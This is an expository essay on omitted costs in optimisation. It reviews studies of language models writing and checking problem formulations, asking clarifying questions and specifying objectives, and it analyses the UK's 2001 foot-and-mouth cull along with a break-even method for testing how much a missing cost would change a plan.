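Designers increasingly have a language model turn a written problem into an objective, constraints and code that solves it. The language model can omit a listed cost, so listing the costs is only the first step. Li and colleagues built OptArgus, a system of several language-model agents, to look for such omissions. It compares the written problem with the mathematical model, and the mathematical model with the code.

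Their catalogue lists 83 types of error: 18 in the objective, 18 in the variables (the quantities the planner may choose), 31 in the constraints and 16 in the code. Errors in the objective include optimising the wrong thing, using the wrong set of terms, attaching a cost to the wrong item or date, combining several goals wrongly, and writing the right goal in the wrong mathematical form.

The full version of Li and colleagues' staffing model minimises the sum over all periods of c<sub>h</sub>H + c<sub>f</sub>F + c<sub>w</sub>W, where H is the number of workers hired, F the number fired and W the number employed, and each c is the corresponding cost per worker. The version that leaves out the cost of firing has the wrong set of terms because it omits c<sub>f</sub>F.

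In an invented example, a firm needs 100 workers in the first month, 60 in the second and 100 in the third. Each worker costs $3,000 a month in wages, $1,000 to hire and $4,000 to fire. Keeping the 40 spare workers through the second month costs $120,000. Firing and rehiring them costs $200,000, so the firm should keep them. If the cost of firing is left out, firing and rehiring appears to cost only $40,000, and the planner fires all 40. Keeping them costs less whenever firing costs more than $2,000 per worker.

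In OptArgus, a conductor agent reads the case and decides which of four specialists to call. Each specialist covers one class of error and returns suspected errors with their evidence. A fixed procedure then merges duplicates, drops weak findings and ranks the rest, and it may report nothing.

Li and colleagues tested it on three sets of models. The clean set contains 484 models that experts had checked and found correct. The injected set contains 1,266 models, each with one deliberately added error. The natural set is the 6,292 expert-labelled models mentioned earlier, which 13 language models wrote for the same 484 problems. For comparison, they gave a single agent the same catalogue and material to check in one pass.

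| Test set | Measure | Single agent | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct models with no false alarm | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Injected | First finding names the right class | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Injected | First finding names the exact type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Natural | F1 for any error | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| Natural | F1 for an error in the objective | 0.404 | 0.541 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed errors and false alarms. An F1 of 0.541 means that for every ten faulty objectives OptArgus found, it missed or wrongly flagged about 17 others, compared with about 30 for the single agent. OptArgus is therefore better at flagging suspicious objectives than at confirming that an objective is correct.

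The scores also depended on the underlying language model, which was DeepSeek-V3.2 in these results. With Qwen3-Max-Preview, the single agent scored 0.578 on objectives, more than OptArgus had scored with DeepSeek, and OptArgus scored 0.630. Removing the specialists' detailed guidance on what to flag and what to leave alone lowered the score on objectives from 0.541 to 0.020, even though there was still a specialist for objectives, so asking an agent to "check the objective" is probably not enough.

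The scores for objectives are based on only 92 faulty objectives in the natural set, and one language model, ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, wrote 35 of them. The experts labelled natural errors only by class, so the study does not show how many of the 92 left out a cost and how many had a different error, such as a wrong sign.

### Why a matching answer is weak evidence

Developers often test a language model's formulation by solving it and comparing the result with a known best value. In the workforce example, an objective that leaves out the firing cost can pass this test. If the firm needs 100 workers every month, the best plan fires nobody, so the total is the same with or without the firing cost. The omission changes the answer only when demand falls, and the test problem may not include such a month.

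If an omitted cost can never be negative and the best plan under the incomplete objective incurs none of it, that plan is also best under the complete objective, with the same total. Getting the same result from both objectives on one problem shows only that the omission did no harm on that problem.

Missing constraints can stay hidden in the same way. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Refai and Ahmed (2025) had a language model formulate an aircraft assignment problem. The result matched the best value exactly, although the language model had reproduced only two of the four constraints. It left out the capacity limit and the rule that an aircraft is either assigned or not, and added a constraint that did not belong.

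A match with the known value is stronger evidence of a correct formulation for some language models than for others. In Li and colleagues' natural set, SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B matched the known value on 90.3% of problems, but experts found only 71.9% of its formulations fully correct. For MiniMax-M2.5, the experts found errors in 1% of the formulations that matched. A developer cannot know which case applies without having experts check a sample of the output.

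A better test uses several problems, each built so that one cost on the list cannot be zero. The problems for a staffing model could include a month in which demand collapses, and those for an evacuation model could include a zone with a hospital in it. This test can still miss a cost, because the known value is calculated from an objective that somebody wrote. If that person forgot the same cost as the planner's designer, the planner's answer will match the known value, and both will be wrong.

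### Asking about missing facts

A language model can also ask about gaps in a problem description before it writes anything. In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, OR-Clarify, to measure how well agents do this. They treat a description as complete if every plausible way of filling its gaps leads to the same mathematical structure. For example, a description is incomplete if one reading makes a courier return to the depot and another does not.

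Each test case begins as a full record of a planning problem, which the researchers split into single facts. The setting and the numbers stay visible. Facts about the objective, the constraints and the modelling assumptions are eligible to be hidden unless the visible text already implies them. For example, 15,000 available production hours implies a limit on production, but a demand for 1,000 units does not imply whether the firm may deliver some of them late. A random procedure hides about half of the eligible facts. The benchmark has 100 cases and 178 hidden facts.

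The agent sees the shortened description and can take up to 20 turns to ask questions before declaring itself ready to build the model. A simulated user has the hidden facts but answers only what the agent asks. In the open version, the agent asks in its own words. In the choice version, it offers three possible answers, and the user can write a short correction if none of them fits. The agent earns credit for a hidden fact only if it asks about that requirement or explicitly checks an assumption about it, so a general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" earns no credit.

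Ge and colleagues record a *silent assumption* when an agent treats one answer to a hidden requirement as settled without having confirmed it. For example, an agent might assert, without asking whether it is true, that every courier returns to the depot. Listing the question as unresolved does not count, so an agent can avoid silent assumptions by keeping a list of what it has left out.

The main score is the share of runs in which the agent recovers every important hidden fact. Opus 4.8, the strongest of four language models, scored 58.3% in both versions, while GPT-5.5 scored 44.9% in the choice version. Newer models may do better, but these results give little reason to assume a capable language model will ask about a missing cost without help.

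InterOPT, Ge and colleagues' own method, provides such help by keeping a written list of gaps. Before each turn, the agent looks for six kinds of missing facts: objectives and trade-offs, the scope of the decision, operating constraints, time limits, relations between things in the model, and whether each rule is strict or flexible. It adds at most three gaps to the list, drafts three questions about gaps it has not yet raised, and picks one. The researchers compared it with other methods, using DeepSeek V4 Pro throughout.

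| Version | Method | All important facts recovered | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No added method | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Open | Interview adapted from ORPilot, an earlier system | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| Open | InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Choice | No added method | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

InterOPT gained most in the choice version, where it asked about four times as many questions as the plain agent. Ten questions are few when the result may determine who leaves a flood plain, so the designer of a disaster planner should accept the longer interview. In the open version, the ORPilot interview did better with about the same number of questions.

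Agents often stopped too soon. In the open version, InterOPT declared itself ready in nearly every run, and an audit judged that it had stopped prematurely in 203 of the 500 runs. The method lets the agent stop while gaps remain on its list. A designer could forbid that, but an empty list would not prove that the agent had found every gap.

The choice version is also relevant to collecting costs with a questionnaire. In the plain agent's runs, none of the three answers fitted in 132 of 1,129 cases. When the researchers removed the option to write a correction and made the user pick the closest answer, the share of runs that recovered every important fact was 44.7% instead of 50.6%. The missing option may not explain the whole difference, because the agents did not ask identical questions in the two conditions. Still, when no listed answer fits, a form without a space for "none of these" makes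 people choose a wrong answer, which is then recorded as fact.

### Turning plain descriptions into an objective

Once people have described what matters, someone has to turn their words into numbers. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested how well the Gemini 3 language model does this on the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks from Pan and colleagues' experiments, with two target objectives for each task. Gemini was given a description of each target and wrote an objective from it. The researchers then ranked 500 simulated runs by the target and by Gemini's objective, and scored how well the two rankings matched, with 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

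The two pandemic targets differ only in the political cost that Pan and colleagues' proxy left out. Both penalise critical illness, strict restrictions and changes of stage. One adds a penalty for tightening restrictions by a stage while infections are low:

10 × (min(ρ − 0.005, 0) / 0.005)²

ρ is the share of the population that was infected, critically ill or dead at the previous step. The penalty is 10 if nobody has been infected and zero once ρ reaches 0.5%. On the same scale, a day at the strictest stage adds a penalty of 0.1. Tightening by one stage in a town with no infections is therefore penalized as heavily as 100 days of the strictest rules, or as having the whole population critically ill for a day.

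Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a language model draft one of their descriptions, which they wanted to resemble what a careful official might write. Its instruction to the planner on political cost is to be "very hesitant" to add restrictions when infections are low. A reader could not work out a ratio of 100 to 1 from those words. A second, more detailed description gives the exchange rates between the terms.

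The language model scored 0.68 with the realistic description and 0.58 with the detailed one on the target without political cost, but below 0.4 with either description on the target with political cost. Across the three tasks, a very detailed description often worked no better than no description.

The researchers' own method, EARS, has two steps. First, one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they draw up a short list of things to measure. EARS then presents pairs of imagined outcomes that differ in at most two of those measures, such as fewer critical cases under a long lockdown and more cases under lighter rules. It learns how much weight to give each measure from which outcome in each pair is preferred.

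EARS did better than direct prompting in most tests, but political cost was still hard to capture. When a language model chose between outcomes using the detailed description, EARS scored 0.71 without political cost and 0.32 with it. With 2,000 choices generated from the target objective itself, the scores were 0.94 and 0.73. Political cost was possibly hard to capture because it arises only when tightening coincides with low infection, and a list that measures each separately cannot express that combination. Designers should record the condition under which such a cost arises as well as the harm.

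EARS can also create omissions, because the facilitator and the stakeholder drop from the objective any goal they can't measure from what the simulator records. Users of the method should add those goals to the list of stated omissions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train policies on the objectives they produced, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation. Agreement on 500 runs is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the runs came from policies being trained on the target objective. A strong planner searches for whatever scores best on the new objective and may find a plan unlike any of the 500. The researchers also did not have human stakeholders make the choices, and they leave open whether people can judge imagined outcomes that could never occur.

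### Costs missing from the answer key

In all these tests, the researchers knew what the right objective contained. Li and colleagues' experts inserted the errors in the injected set and judged the natural set against the written problems. Ge and colleagues hid facts they had on record. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared each result with a formula.

A bad objective can therefore get a perfect score. Given the detailed description of one traffic target, the language model wrote exactly the objective described and scored 1.00. That target was average speed, the proxy that had led Pan and colleagues' larger networks to leave cars waiting on the slip road.

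The simulated users in OR-Clarify also differ from most people who commission a planner, because they know every hidden fact but disclose none unless asked. A real emergency manager may mention the hospital without being asked, which would make the agent's task easier than it is in the benchmark. But the same manager may never have thought about clinics in the host towns, in which case even a direct question about them won't get a useful answer.

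Suppose researchers made an OR-Clarify case from the military base planner's specification. The full record would contain the facilities, the perimeter and the need to expand, but not the villagers. The benchmark would therefore give an agent no credit for asking who already lived on the site, even though that is the most important question about the plan.

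## Diagnosing an extreme recommendation

Even a careful list of costs will have gaps, so someone also has to examine what the planner recommends. If the recommendation is drastic, a short series of checks can help show whether a missing cost led to it. Britain's slaughter of livestock during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic is a good test case, because the goals and most of the costs are on record and experts still disagree about whether killing so many healthy animals was right.

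### The checks in order

The first step is to list each choice in the plan beside the limits on it. In the invented town above, the planner sends 80,000 people away, uses all 16 units of bus time and leaves the refuges empty. For a linear model, optimisation software can also report how much the score would rise if a limit were one unit looser. A seventeenth unit of bus time would let the planner send 5,000 more people away and add 5 to its score, so bus time is limiting the plan. A linear model stops at a corner even when nothing is wrong, so this step shows where to look for a problem but not whether there is one.

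For each choice that the plan sets to its highest or lowest allowed value, a reviewer can ask what people lose at that value and whether the objective counts the loss. In the town example, the objective leaves out the harm done by the trip out. The reviewer can also check the constraints, since one of them may already cover the loss.

An analyst can then ask an experienced practitioner what they would do, preferably before they see the planner's answer. The analyst scores the practitioner's plan with the planner's objective and works out what missing cost would make it the better plan. Suppose an emergency manager would send 60,000 people out of town and 40,000 to refuges. That plan scores 76 and the planner's scores 80, so the manager's plan is better if sending the extra 20,000 people out of town does more than 4 death-equivalents of harm. This is a break-even value, which the next section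 covers. The manager can then say whether that much harm is plausible. If no plausible cost is large enough, the manager is either relying on a different prediction or wrong.

The next step is to rule out a bad forecast, bad data and software faults. By this stage the reviewer knows which few predictions the plan depends on, and can compare those with past events and on-site reports. To look for software faults, the reviewer can recalculate the plan's score separately, confirm that the plan obeys every constraint, and see whether a second solver finds a better plan.

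A plan that passes all these checks may be correct even if people dislike it. They may find it harsh or have expected something else, but neither reaction shows that a cost is missing unless someone can name the loss. The automatic detectors described earlier cannot determine whether a cost is missing either.

### The epidemic and the slaughter

Ministers and officials, not a computer, chose the slaughter of 2001, on the advice of vets and of scientists who ran models of the epidemic. But they had a goal, a set of possible actions and predictions of what each action would do, so the same checks apply to their decision.

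Foot-and-mouth is a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, sheep, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. It causes fever and blisters and can make animals lame or reduce their milk, but it rarely kills adults. A vet suspected it at an Essex abattoir on 19 February 2001, and a laboratory confirmed it the next day. By then infected sheep had passed through several markets and at least 57 farms had the virus, according to *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The last case came on 30 September, when the official count of infected farms was 2,026.

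The authorities killed 4.2 million animals to control the disease, about 1.2 million of them on farms next to infected ones. Another 2.3 million died under two schemes, mostly a welfare scheme, for animals that farmers could not move or sell. The total of over six million leaves out many newborn lambs and calves. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) puts the number of deaths at about ten million.

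Officials at first followed the traditional policy of killing the animals on infected farms and on "dangerous contacts", farms whose animals a vet believed the virus might have reached. From 23 February they also banned livestock movements nationwide. In mid-March the government's scientific advisers warned that the ministry was not keeping up with the disease and that new cases could grow exponentially. The government then added two wider culls. It killed sheep within 3 kilometres of infected farms in north Cumbria and south-west Scotland. From 26 or 27 March, it also set out to kill the animals on every farm in the country that bordered an infected one, a policy called the *contiguous cull*.

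Models shaped both how widely and how quickly animals were killed. *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of uncertainty in disease modelling, reports that the models suggested culling neighbouring farms, and doing so quickly, would help. This became the 24/48 rule, which required animals on an infected farm to be killed within 24 hours of diagnosis and those on neighbouring farms within 48. According to *Parallels, differences and lessons*, a later comparison with COVID-19, the models' projections also influenced whether the public thought the epidemic was under control. The public treated each rise in cases as a failure, although no measure could show results for at least one incubation period.

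The models had narrow goals. According to The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease*, a team at Imperial College looked for the best way to slow the epidemic. It recommended slaughtering sick animals within 24 hours and then culling everything within 1.5 kilometres. In *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009) later re-examined the epidemic with an adapted version of a different model, which Keeling and others had built in 2001. They judged each policy mainly by its "epidemic impact", the number of farms that lost their livestock because of infection or as a precaution, and also recorded how long the epidemic lasted.

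### Choices at their limits

Several of the government's choices were as extreme as possible. Officials killed every susceptible animal on an infected farm, whether or not it was sick. The ban on moving livestock covered the whole country, and some local authorities closed every footpath in their area. Officials vaccinated no animals. The Prime Minister promised whatever resources were needed, and the Treasury set no limit on spending.

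The contiguous cull was less extreme in practice than the written policy. From 26 April officials could spare some cattle and rare breeds, and they never culled the animals on every neighbouring farm. Even so, the authorities killed nearly ten times as many animals for disease control in 2001 as in the previous large epidemic, although fewer farms were infected. In that epidemic, in 1967–68, 2,364 farms were infected and the authorities killed 442,000 animals. Part of the difference comes from the kind of farm affected, since the earlier epidemic mainly affected dairy herds in Cheshire, while sheep spread the later one around the country.

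Only 18.6% of the farms that lost animals to disease control were officially infected, according to Tildesley and colleagues. Officials killed the animals on about 5,300 other farms because these were dangerous contacts or neighbours of infected farms, and on about 3,300 more in the 3-kilometre cull and similar local culls. Most of the losses to examine are therefore herds with no confirmed infection.

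### Costs outside the goal

Tildesley and colleagues' score counts a healthy herd killed as a precaution the same as an infected one, so it does include the slaughter of healthy animals, which caused much of the public anger. But a smallholding with twenty sheep counts as much as a dairy farm with 500 cows, and the score has no term for farmers' distress, public money or businesses outside farming.

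The government's goal of ending the disease quickly also left out most of the countryside. Anderson (2002) led the official inquiry and found in its report, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001*, that ministers at first treated the outbreak as a farming matter. The Cabinet first discussed the outbreak on 1 March, but tourism did not come up until 14 March.

The footpath closures are the clearest example of the damage this caused. By 2 March local authorities could close all the paths in their area, including those far from any infected farm. Officials had known since 26 February that closures on this scale would affect the whole rural economy, in which tourism is a bigger business than agriculture. The agriculture ministry opposed the Countryside Agency, a public body, when it warned on 2 March that the rural economy could lose £2 billion. Anderson could find no explicit veterinary or scientific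 advice behind the wider closures, so the government had estimated neither their benefit nor their cost. It had also not worked out how to reopen the paths. On 16 March it withdrew the power to impose new blanket closures, but the remaining ones lasted until July.

These closures had wide support at the time. The National Farmers' Union demanded them, and the National Trust backed them, though it later called them the most costly decision of the outbreak. A quick poll of interested organisations in the last week of February would probably not have revealed the missing cost.

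The nationwide ban on moving livestock caused a different kind of hidden harm. Farmers could not take animals to market, fresh pasture or shelter, and some animals began to suffer. On 22 March the government set up a scheme that paid farmers to have these animals killed, and it later added another for lambs that would normally have been exported. The two schemes account for more than a third of the animals in the official total. The National Audit Office found that the ministry had expected farmers to use the welfare scheme only as a last resort, but the payments were so attractive that applications overwhelmed the agency running it. Some farmers may therefore have had animals killed for the payment when they had alternatives.

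Before 2001, the ministry had followed European guidance and planned for no more than ten infected farms at a time. The National Audit Office concluded that, because officials did not consider a larger outbreak, they gave little thought beforehand to its effect on non-farming businesses or its economic costs. The ministry had not formally consulted other departments, local authorities, farmers' representatives or the veterinary profession about its national plan. The Office accepted that no plan could have dealt with everything that happened, but recommended that future plans cover a range of outbreak sizes and consider the economic, financial and environmental effects of each control method. After another outbreak in 2007, the UK government's *Foot and Mouth Review 2007*, again by Anderson, still listed cost-benefit analysis among the lessons.

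### Lost revenue and national loss

Tourism lost far more revenue than farming did, but the figures measure different things, and adding them up gives a misleading total.

| Who bore it | Estimate | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, food and their suppliers | £0.6 billion | Net cost, after compensation |
| Tourism and its suppliers | £4.5–5.4 billion | Lost revenue |
| Public sector | Over £3 billion | Direct spending, including about £1.2 billion in compensation for slaughtered animals |
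| Whole economy | Under 0.2% of GDP, or less than £2 billion | Net effect on national output |

Suppose a family cancels a £500 week at a Cumbrian farmhouse and spends the money at a British seaside hotel instead. The farmhouse loses £500 of revenue and the hotel gains it, so national revenue doesn't change. The farmhouse's owner also loses less than £500, because they save the cost of breakfasts and laundry. If the family spends the money in France instead, Britain does lose revenue.

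The National Audit Office gives the same explanation. Many of the losses were matched by equal spending elsewhere, and some domestic visitors went to market towns and coastal resorts instead. National output fell because fewer foreigners came, more Britons holidayed abroad, meat and livestock exports dropped and meat imports rose. The net effect of losing foreign visitors was a little over £400 million, less than a tenth of the headline loss to tourism.

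A planner that included all the lost revenue would therefore overstate the national cost of closing the countryside. But the net figure understates the full cost. It doesn't show that the farmhouse owner may go bankrupt while the hotel prospers, and Anderson found that rural and tourist businesses received very little compensation. GDP also counts the work of disinfecting farms as output, although only the disease made that work necessary, and it leaves out distress. The designer should include the net loss as a national cost and record separately who bears the gross loss.

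### What experienced vets would have done

Mansley, writing as a government vet in *The Challenge of FMD Control in the 2001 UK FMD Epidemic* (2004), credits the traditional measures with controlling the spread of foot-and-mouth disease: the movement ban, rapid slaughter on infected farms and on farms vets judged to be at risk, inspections of neighbouring livestock, and strict cleaning of people and vehicles. In extensive sheep flocks, where he expects the disease to die out by itself, he suggests officials could have restricted suspect animals and taken blood samples instead of killing them at once. Under his approach, neighbouring farms would have kept their animals unless a vet had reason to think the animals had been exposed.

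In Tildesley and colleagues' model, putting more weight on lost farms or on the length of the epidemic would not make the vets' plan, which has no contiguous cull, the best one, because it does worse on both measures. In simulations without a contiguous cull, but with the other culls of 2001, about 13,100 farms are lost on average and the epidemic lasts 346 days. With a contiguous cull on the scale of 2001, and neighbours picked at random, the averages are about 10,400 farms and 208 days. The objective would favour the vets' plan only if it treated killing a healthy herd as much worse than killing an infected one.

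Mansley's main argument is that the contiguous cull achieved little because the traditional measures had already brought the spread under control. The vets and the modellers therefore differed mainly in their predictions of what the cull would achieve, and adding a cost to the objective would not have resolved that disagreement.

Emergency vaccination was another possibility. At the height of the epidemic, the ministry drew up plans to vaccinate cattle in Cumbria and in Dumfries and Galloway, but farmers, vets, retailers and food manufacturers would not support them. Tildesley and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which the fewest farms were lost when vaccination was well targeted and animals were slaughtered only on infected farms and dangerous contacts. Vaccination might not have spared many animals in practice. The Netherlands vaccinated livestock around its 26 infected farms and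 then slaughtered the vaccinated animals too, bringing the total number slaughtered there to 268,000.

### Forecasts, data and software

Since the vets and the modellers disagreed about what the cull would do, the disease models need closer examination. In the one Tildesley and colleagues used, an infected farm i passes the virus to an uninfected farm j at a rate of

susceptibility of j × infectiousness of i × K(d)

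A farm's susceptibility and infectiousness both rise with the numbers of sheep and cattle on it, but not in proportion. K(d) describes how the risk changes with the distance d between the two farms. The researchers estimated K(d) from infections that investigators had traced to their source. The computer then simulates the epidemic many times, with chance determining which farms catch the virus, and compares the average result under each culling policy.

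The map behind this calculation is crude. The farming census gives each farm a single location, usually the farmhouse, so the modellers had to infer which farms were neighbours by drawing a cell around each point, even though farms often consist of scattered fields. The distance rule also assumes a uniform landscape, which probably made the model less accurate for individual farms, according to *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity*, a study of two areas of Scotland.

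The infection records also had faults. Mansley reports that laboratory tests were negative for a quarter of the farms officially counted as infected. From 26 March vets could confirm the disease from visible signs alone, and in sheep those signs are easy to confuse with other conditions. A negative sample does not prove that a farm was free of the virus, but each false alarm would have led to the slaughter of the neighbours' animals as well.

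In *Destructive tension* (2011), Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues call the models behind the contiguous cull "severely flawed". They object that the modellers used data from dissimilar epidemics and inaccurate livestock numbers, and made highly improbable assumptions about when infected herds give off virus and how much. Kitching and colleagues describe the models as unvalidated, meaning nobody had shown their predictions were reliable before the government acted on them. David King, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, told Parliament that the models used data from the outbreak itself, including its incubation periods. Both accounts of the data could be partly right if the modellers took some values from that outbreak and others from older ones.

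Tildesley, Keeling and other modellers checked the 2001 model farm by farm in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* (2008). The model's accuracy in predicting which farms would report infection was only 5% to 15%. Two runs of the same model agreed about as poorly, because chance largely determines which farm catches the virus next. A model can be this inaccurate about individual farms and still predict the total number of infected farms well, so the modellers concluded that the 2001 model represented the epidemic reliably. The low accuracy therefore doesn't make the model useless, but the study doesn't show that the model correctly predicts what happens without a cull.

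In 2001 the forecasts of case numbers closely matched later counts. But if a forecast assumes a cull and the cull takes place, a close match is weak evidence of how the epidemic would have gone without one. Tildesley and colleagues' later study has a similar weakness, because they estimated the model's parameter values from the same epidemic for which they wanted to simulate alternatives.

Software error is a less likely explanation, because several groups with separate models favoured wider culling, and Tildesley and colleagues' study compared a short list of policies instead of searching millions of possible plans. Small differences between the study's averages are still a poor basis for choosing a policy. Culling every neighbour loses 9,223 farms on average and culling only the riskiest neighbours loses 9,287, but single runs of the first policy range from about 7,500 to 11,000.

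### Evidence on whether the contiguous cull worked

The critics' strongest argument is that the spread was already under control before the contiguous cull began. Confirmed cases peaked on about 27 March. Animals take roughly five days to show signs, so Mansley estimates that the spread had come under control nationally by 22 March, four days before the cull began, and by 17 March in Devon and in Dumfries and Galloway. Mansley and colleagues later put the gap at seven days. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* also dates the start of national culling to shortly after the peak, and finds that the epidemic's growth rate had been falling.

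The cull therefore cannot have caused the peak, but it could still have shortened the decline that followed. Suppose each infected farm infects 0.9 others on average. The epidemic shrinks slowly, and each infected farm eventually leads to nine more (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on). If further measures cut the average to 0.5, each leads to only one more. The contiguous cull could therefore still have saved many farms, even if the traditional measures had already stopped the epidemic from growing.

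Mansley also points to north Cumbria, which had 700 infected farms but no contiguous cull. Half of the premises kept their animals, yet cases rose and fell just as they did in the rest of the country. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real farms, but nobody picked the area at random. Officials were also killing sheep within 3 kilometres of infected farms in the same county, so the comparison is not between culling and no culling.

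He adds that in more than half of Cumbrian cases the virus travelled further than 1.5 kilometres, beyond the reach of a cull of neighbouring farms. This is good reason to doubt that the contiguous cull alone could have stopped the epidemic, though it could still have prevented some of the spread over shorter distances.

The 3-kilometre cull has weaker support. It was meant to remove sheep that carried the virus without obvious signs, but the flocks tested had little hidden infection to remove. Laboratories tested blood from 115 of the culled flocks and found evidence of infection in two, according to Mansley, or one, according to the later paper. The cull also began after the peak and took six weeks.

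At a debate reported by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2002), a speaker complained that few of the neighbouring farms tested positive either. The reply was that officials meant to kill the animals before the virus reached them, so negative tests were to be expected. Tildesley and colleagues cite estimates that as few as several per cent of the farms culled as a precaution had the virus. If the figure was 4%, officials culled 24 uninfected farms for each infected one. In the researchers' model, this can still be worthwhile because removing healthy herds leaves the virus fewer places to spread.

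Their main results use the delays between diagnosis and slaughter that occurred in 2001.

| Policy | Farms losing livestock (average) | Range for 95% of runs | Days (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 | 9,499–16,188 | 346 |
| Neighbours at lowest risk | 11,405 | 9,105–13,186 | 234 |
| Neighbours picked at random | 10,413 | 8,504–11,796 | 208 |
| Neighbours at highest risk | 9,287 | 7,965–10,743 | 191 |
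| All neighbours | 9,223 | 7,525–11,040 | 195 |
| Everything within 0.8 km, no contiguous cull | 11,125 | 8,620–13,845 | 137 |

The real epidemic lasted 220 days and led to the loss of 10,598 farms, about 2,500 fewer than the average model run without a contiguous cull. But 10,598 is well inside the range of those runs, so even if the model is right, an epidemic as small as the real one could have happened without the contiguous cull.

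Tildesley and colleagues criticise officials for mostly culling small flocks of sheep, although farms with many cattle were at greater risk. They estimate that this poor targeting led to the loss of another 1,000 to 2,000 farms and prolonged the outbreak by up to a month. They also find that a single national rule does not suit every county. For an outbreak starting in Devon, culling neighbouring farms cuts the average loss from 1,029 farms to 469, while in Surrey it raises the loss from 30 to 32. These figures suggest that culling too much usually wastes a few farms, whereas culling too little can lose hundreds, but only if the model describes the spread correctly.

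### A harsh plan that may have been right

Public anger alone does not show that the cull was a mistake. Anderson wrote that the culls of apparently healthy animals became very unpopular "despite their contribution to disease control". In 2001 France, Ireland and the Netherlands also killed livestock as a precaution, and they killed more animals per infected farm than Britain did. The Netherlands killed about 10,300 per infected farm, compared with 2,070 in Britain. The outbreaks in these three countries were small and short, possibly because they acted forcefully and early, or because they knew about Britain's outbreak and looked for the disease before it could spread.

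A European Parliament committee was less convinced. The Independent's *Cull of 6.5m animals 'may not have affected' spread of foot-and-mouth* reported that the committee's draft conclusions called it "controversial and doubtful" whether the contiguous cull had curbed the epidemic. The British ministry maintained that the cull had saved many animals from infection. Both positions are judgements on the evidence above and add no new evidence.

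The anger did have practical effects. Some farmers resisted the contiguous cull, and Mansley thinks the policy of slaughter on suspicion lost the support of farmers and vets, on whom the campaign depended. A prediction of what a cull will achieve should allow for people who refuse to cooperate.

### Omitted cost or disputed forecast

One way to separate the two faults is to correct the objective, keep the forecasts the same and see which decisions change. Counting the harm to visitors and rural businesses would probably have kept footpaths open outside the infected areas, since no explicit scientific advice supported closing them. The closures therefore resulted mainly from an omitted cost. Counting the harm to animals stranded by the movement ban would probably not have ended the ban, which Mansley considers the measure that did most to limit the epidemic. It might have led officials to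 allow safe movements sooner, or to pay less for slaughter.

Even with the same costs added, the decision whether to kill the animals on neighbouring farms depends on the forecast. If the vets are right, the contiguous cull achieved little and was wasteful under almost any objective. If the modellers are right, it saved farms and ended the epidemic months earlier, which also helped tourism.

Counting tourism might even have justified more slaughter. In Tildesley and colleagues' simulations, killing all livestock within 0.8 kilometres of an infected farm shortens the epidemic by almost two months compared with the best contiguous culls, but loses over 1,800 more farms. It becomes the best policy in the table if ending the epidemic one day sooner is worth the livestock of about 34 farms. A shorter epidemic would have let visitors return and farmers move their animals sooner. But pictures of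 burning carcasses had also driven visitors away, so extra killing could have offset some of the gain to tourism.

It is uncertain what would have happened in 2001 without the contiguous cull, because every estimate relies either on a model whose assumptions the critics reject or on comparisons between areas that differed in other ways. The share of the tourism losses that came from closed footpaths, rather than pyres or general alarm, is also unknown. Even for overseas visitors, the Treasury estimated only that the disease caused up to half of the fall in numbers. Tildesley and colleagues leave open how to weigh a shorter epidemic against more culled farms. Better data on the virus would not answer that question, because the answer depends on how much slaughter people will accept to end the restrictions sooner.

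## Testing how much a missing cost would change the plan

A reviewer who finds a missing cost often doesn't know how large it is. Measuring it could take months, and a flood planner may have only hours. The reviewer can instead add the cost to the objective, solve the problem again for a range of sizes, and record the sizes at which the recommended plan changes. If the plan changes only at implausible sizes, the omission doesn't matter for this decision. If it changes at a very small size, a rough estimate may be enough to correct the plan.

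### Adding a cost of unknown size

Let S be a plan's score on the existing objective, and let H be the amount of omitted harm the plan causes, such as the number of patients it moves. The reviewer gives each unit of harm an unknown price w, and the planner maximises S − wH. Suppose plan A has a higher score than plan B but causes more harm. The two are equally good when

w = (S<sub>A</sub> − S<sub>B</sub>) / (H<sub>A</sub> − H<sub>B</sub>)

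This is the break-even value. Plan A is better below it and plan B is better above it.

In the invented flood with ten zones, evacuating the tenth zone avoids only about 0.02 expected deaths. Evacuating all ten is therefore best only if the omitted cost per zone is equivalent to less than about 0.02 deaths. At $10 million per statistical life, that is roughly $20 for each of the zone's 10,000 residents.

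| Omitted cost per zone (death-equivalents) | Same cost per resident | Zones to empty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Below $20 | 10 |
| 0.02–0.04 | $20–39 | 9 |
| 0.04–0.08 | $39–78 | 8 |
| 0.08–0.16 | $78–156 | 7 |
| 0.16–0.31 | $156–313 | 6 |
| 0.31–0.63 | $313–625 | 5 |
| 0.63–1.25 | $625–1,250 | 4 |
| 1.25–2.5 | $1,250–2,500 | 3 |
| 2.5–5 | $2,500–5,000 | 2 |
| 5–10 | $5,000–10,000 | 1 |
| Above 10 | Above $10,000 | 0 |

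A night's lodging or a lost day's pay would usually exceed $20, so the reviewer can reject the ten-zone plan without measuring anything.

The planner has to be free to choose any plan each time it re-solves the problem. A reviewer who compared ten zones only with three would calculate a break-even value of 0.35 per zone, which is 18 times too high, because a much smaller cost per zone would already make nine zones better than ten.

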